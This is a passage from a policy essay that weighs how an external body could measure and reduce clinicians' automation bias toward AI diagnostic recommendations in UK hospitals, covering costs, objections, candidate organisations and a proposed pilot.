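| 1% | 2,000 | 400 | 100 | £50,000 |
| 0.2% | 400 | 80 | 20 | £250,000 |

Many lost judgements do no lasting damage. If one in ten causes serious harm, the middle row comes to £500,000 for each serious harm prevented. That might be good value for preventing a missed cancer but not a week of unnecessary tablets. The quarter is the least certain figure, because no outside body has yet tried to reduce automation bias and measured the result.

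Recording clinicians' first judgements would also take up hospitals' time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's analysis added as much as 92 seconds per case. At that rate, 2,000 cases a year would take about 51 extra hours. Recording a tenth of cases would take only five hours, but it would capture just two of the hospital's 20 wrong recommendations, so about 47 hospitals would have to take part to collect 93 wrong recommendations in a year. It would be more efficient to record every case for a few uses of AI where mistakes are serious and the correct answer usually becomes known.

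### Six practical objections

Dash counts 150 or 160 organisations concerned with the quality of care in the UK, and another regulator could ask hospitals for data they already send elsewhere. Duplication is a good reason to give oversight of automation bias to an existing organisation, but it doesn't show that anyone is already providing it. Respondents to the UK call for evidence were also divided on whether regulation is too strict, with 65% of industry respondents calling the current rules somewhat or too restrictive and 77% of patients and the public calling them somewhat or too loose.

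Reporting would fall to doctors who are already short of time to check the AI's advice. If they had to fill in a form for every case, the monitoring itself could cause rushed decisions. Software can automatically log the AI's outputs and version and the doctor's final decision, so the main extra task would be recording the doctor's first judgement, made before seeing the AI's advice. In radiology, a provisional report could serve as that record.

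Agarwal and colleagues make the best case against delay. They argue that governments examine the risks of adopting a technology much more closely than the risks of waiting, and that waiting most hurts people with the least access to care. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, so for many patients there the alternative to an AI reading may be no reading. But Agarwal and colleagues also want independent oversight of safety, performance and bias, with strong monitoring after a product goes into use, so their objection applies mainly to long checks before approval. Monitoring could still slow adoption if hospitals avoided useful software for fear of a bad result, which is a reason to publish the benefits of AI alongside the errors.

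Privacy is hard to protect because the body has to connect an AI output with a diagnosis that another hospital may make two years later, so someone must be able to identify the patient. Hospitals or a public registry could make the link and pass on records without names. But if a small hospital has only 20 wrong AI recommendations a year, a patient's age and diagnosis might be enough to identify her, and a shift rota might identify the doctor, so manufacturers should receive only pooled results.

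An external body may also come to see problems as the industry does, because it needs people who understand the software, and many of them work for the companies that make it. According to the MHRA, the trade association ABHI contributed to the technology working group that informed the UK Commission's recommendations. This is not evidence of improper influence, and excluding manufacturers would have deprived the Commission of useful knowledge. The risk is greater for a permanent body that relies on manufacturers for both income and data. Public funding, a duty to publish its methods, and access for outside researchers to check its results would reduce that risk.

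Doctors may also behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. If they follow 50% of wrong recommendations in ordinary work but 30% during a monitored month, the hospital will look much safer than it usually is. If monitoring is permanent, the extra care might last, though people usually get used to being watched. Doctors could also protect themselves by rejecting more of the AI's advice, correct as well as wrong. In the example of 1,000 patients, rejecting an extra 2% of the AI's 900 correct recommendations could turn up to 18 right decisions into wrong ones, about half as many as wrong advice did. The body would therefore have to report both kinds of error and compare the logs from before and after monitoring began.

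### Who could do the work

None of the existing organisations could carry out the whole procedure with its present powers.

| Option | Access to doctors' decisions | Power to change practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger product regulator | Only if hospitals have to supply them | Over manufacturers | Can't change a hospital's schedule |
| Hospital committee | Full, for its own cases | Over staff and schedules | Too few errors, and reasons to keep quiet |
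| Professional body | Voluntary audits | Standards and training | Represents the doctors it would assess |
| Safety investigator | Can demand records for an investigation | Recommendations only | Few cases and no continuous count |
| New monitoring body | Depends on the law that creates it | Depends on the law that creates it | Cost, delay and more duplication |

The UK Commission recommended a stronger product regulator, which makes sense if the main problem is a confusing screen or a misleading accuracy figure. It makes less sense if the same product works well in one hospital and badly in another, because the cause is then probably staffing or workload.

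Hospital committees can act fastest. A committee could lengthen reading sessions next month, while a national body would still be collecting data. It could also usefully review individual errors without statistics, as doctors have long done with unexpected deaths. But it couldn't tell whether its doctors were unusually prone to follow the AI.

Professional bodies have the specialists needed to judge whether a tumour was visible on a scan. The Royal College of Radiologists has welcomed monitoring of AI devices in use and promised a national lecture series to educate doctors about AI. Lectures are a weak remedy on the evidence so far, and the college's members would probably be more useful as blinded reviewers. Price's proposal, summarised by The Regulatory Review, also relies on experts to audit random samples, mainly to confirm that the software runs as intended. The same experts could review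 the doctors' decisions.

A combination looks better than any single option. Hospitals would record the decisions, specialists from the professional bodies would review a sample, an existing public body would pool and compare the results, and the care inspectorate would order changes. This would require a new legal duty on hospitals to record and share first judgements, but no new organisation.

A pilot could test the plan before Parliament imposed that duty. Twenty volunteer hospitals would follow the procedure for a year. Ten of them, chosen at random, would then receive their results and agree to make changes before a second year of measurement. At 20 wrong recommendations per hospital, each group would have about 200 a year, just enough to detect a fall from 50% to 30% in the share that doctors followed. If doctors turned out to follow only 5% of wrong advice, an external body would have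 little to correct. If they followed half of it and the ten hospitals that received their results did no better in the second year, the pilot would have shown that the body could find automation bias but not reduce it.
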